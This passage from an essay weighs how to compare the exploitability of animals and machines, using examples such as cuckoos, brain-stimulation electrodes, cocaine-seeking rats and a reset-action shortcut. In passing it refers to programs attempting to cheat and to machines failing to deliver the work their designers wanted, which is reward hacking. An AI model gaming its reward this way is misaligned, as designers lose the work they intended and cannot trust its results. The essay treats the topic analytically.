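Comparing animals and machines would require a common measure of exploitability that separates how often redirection occurs from how long it lasts. Suppose a false cue redirects 90% of animals for one hour each, and a drug redirects 15% of them for 1,000 hours each. The cue affects six times as many animals, but the average time lost across the whole group is 0.9 hours per animal for the cue and 150 hours for the drug.

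The measure would also have to record how much access the exploiter had. A cuckoo has to work through its host's senses, whereas Olds's electrodes and Metoyer's reset action bypassed the senses. Comparing a machine whose designer had built in a shortcut with an animal that only saw a false cue would be misleading. A fair comparison would match the access and the effort needed to produce the fake. It would also offer both systems a real alternative, because rats looked much more vulnerable to cocaine before researchers let them choose saccharin.

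Researchers seldom report the many objects that a gull chick ignores or a program's failed attempts to cheat. Published cases can show that a system is exploitable, but without the failures they can't show how often an attempt succeeds.

The hardest part would be measuring the loss. For a hungry animal, researchers could count the energy it failed to obtain, and for a machine, the work its designer wanted but didn't get. For a warbler, the loss might be four chicks if the standard is offspring, or only some wasted effort if the standard is the parent's own survival. For an addicted person, it depends on whether drug-seeking has become one of their purposes. Researchers could report the loss by more than one standard, but to calculate it they would first have to decide what the drive is for.
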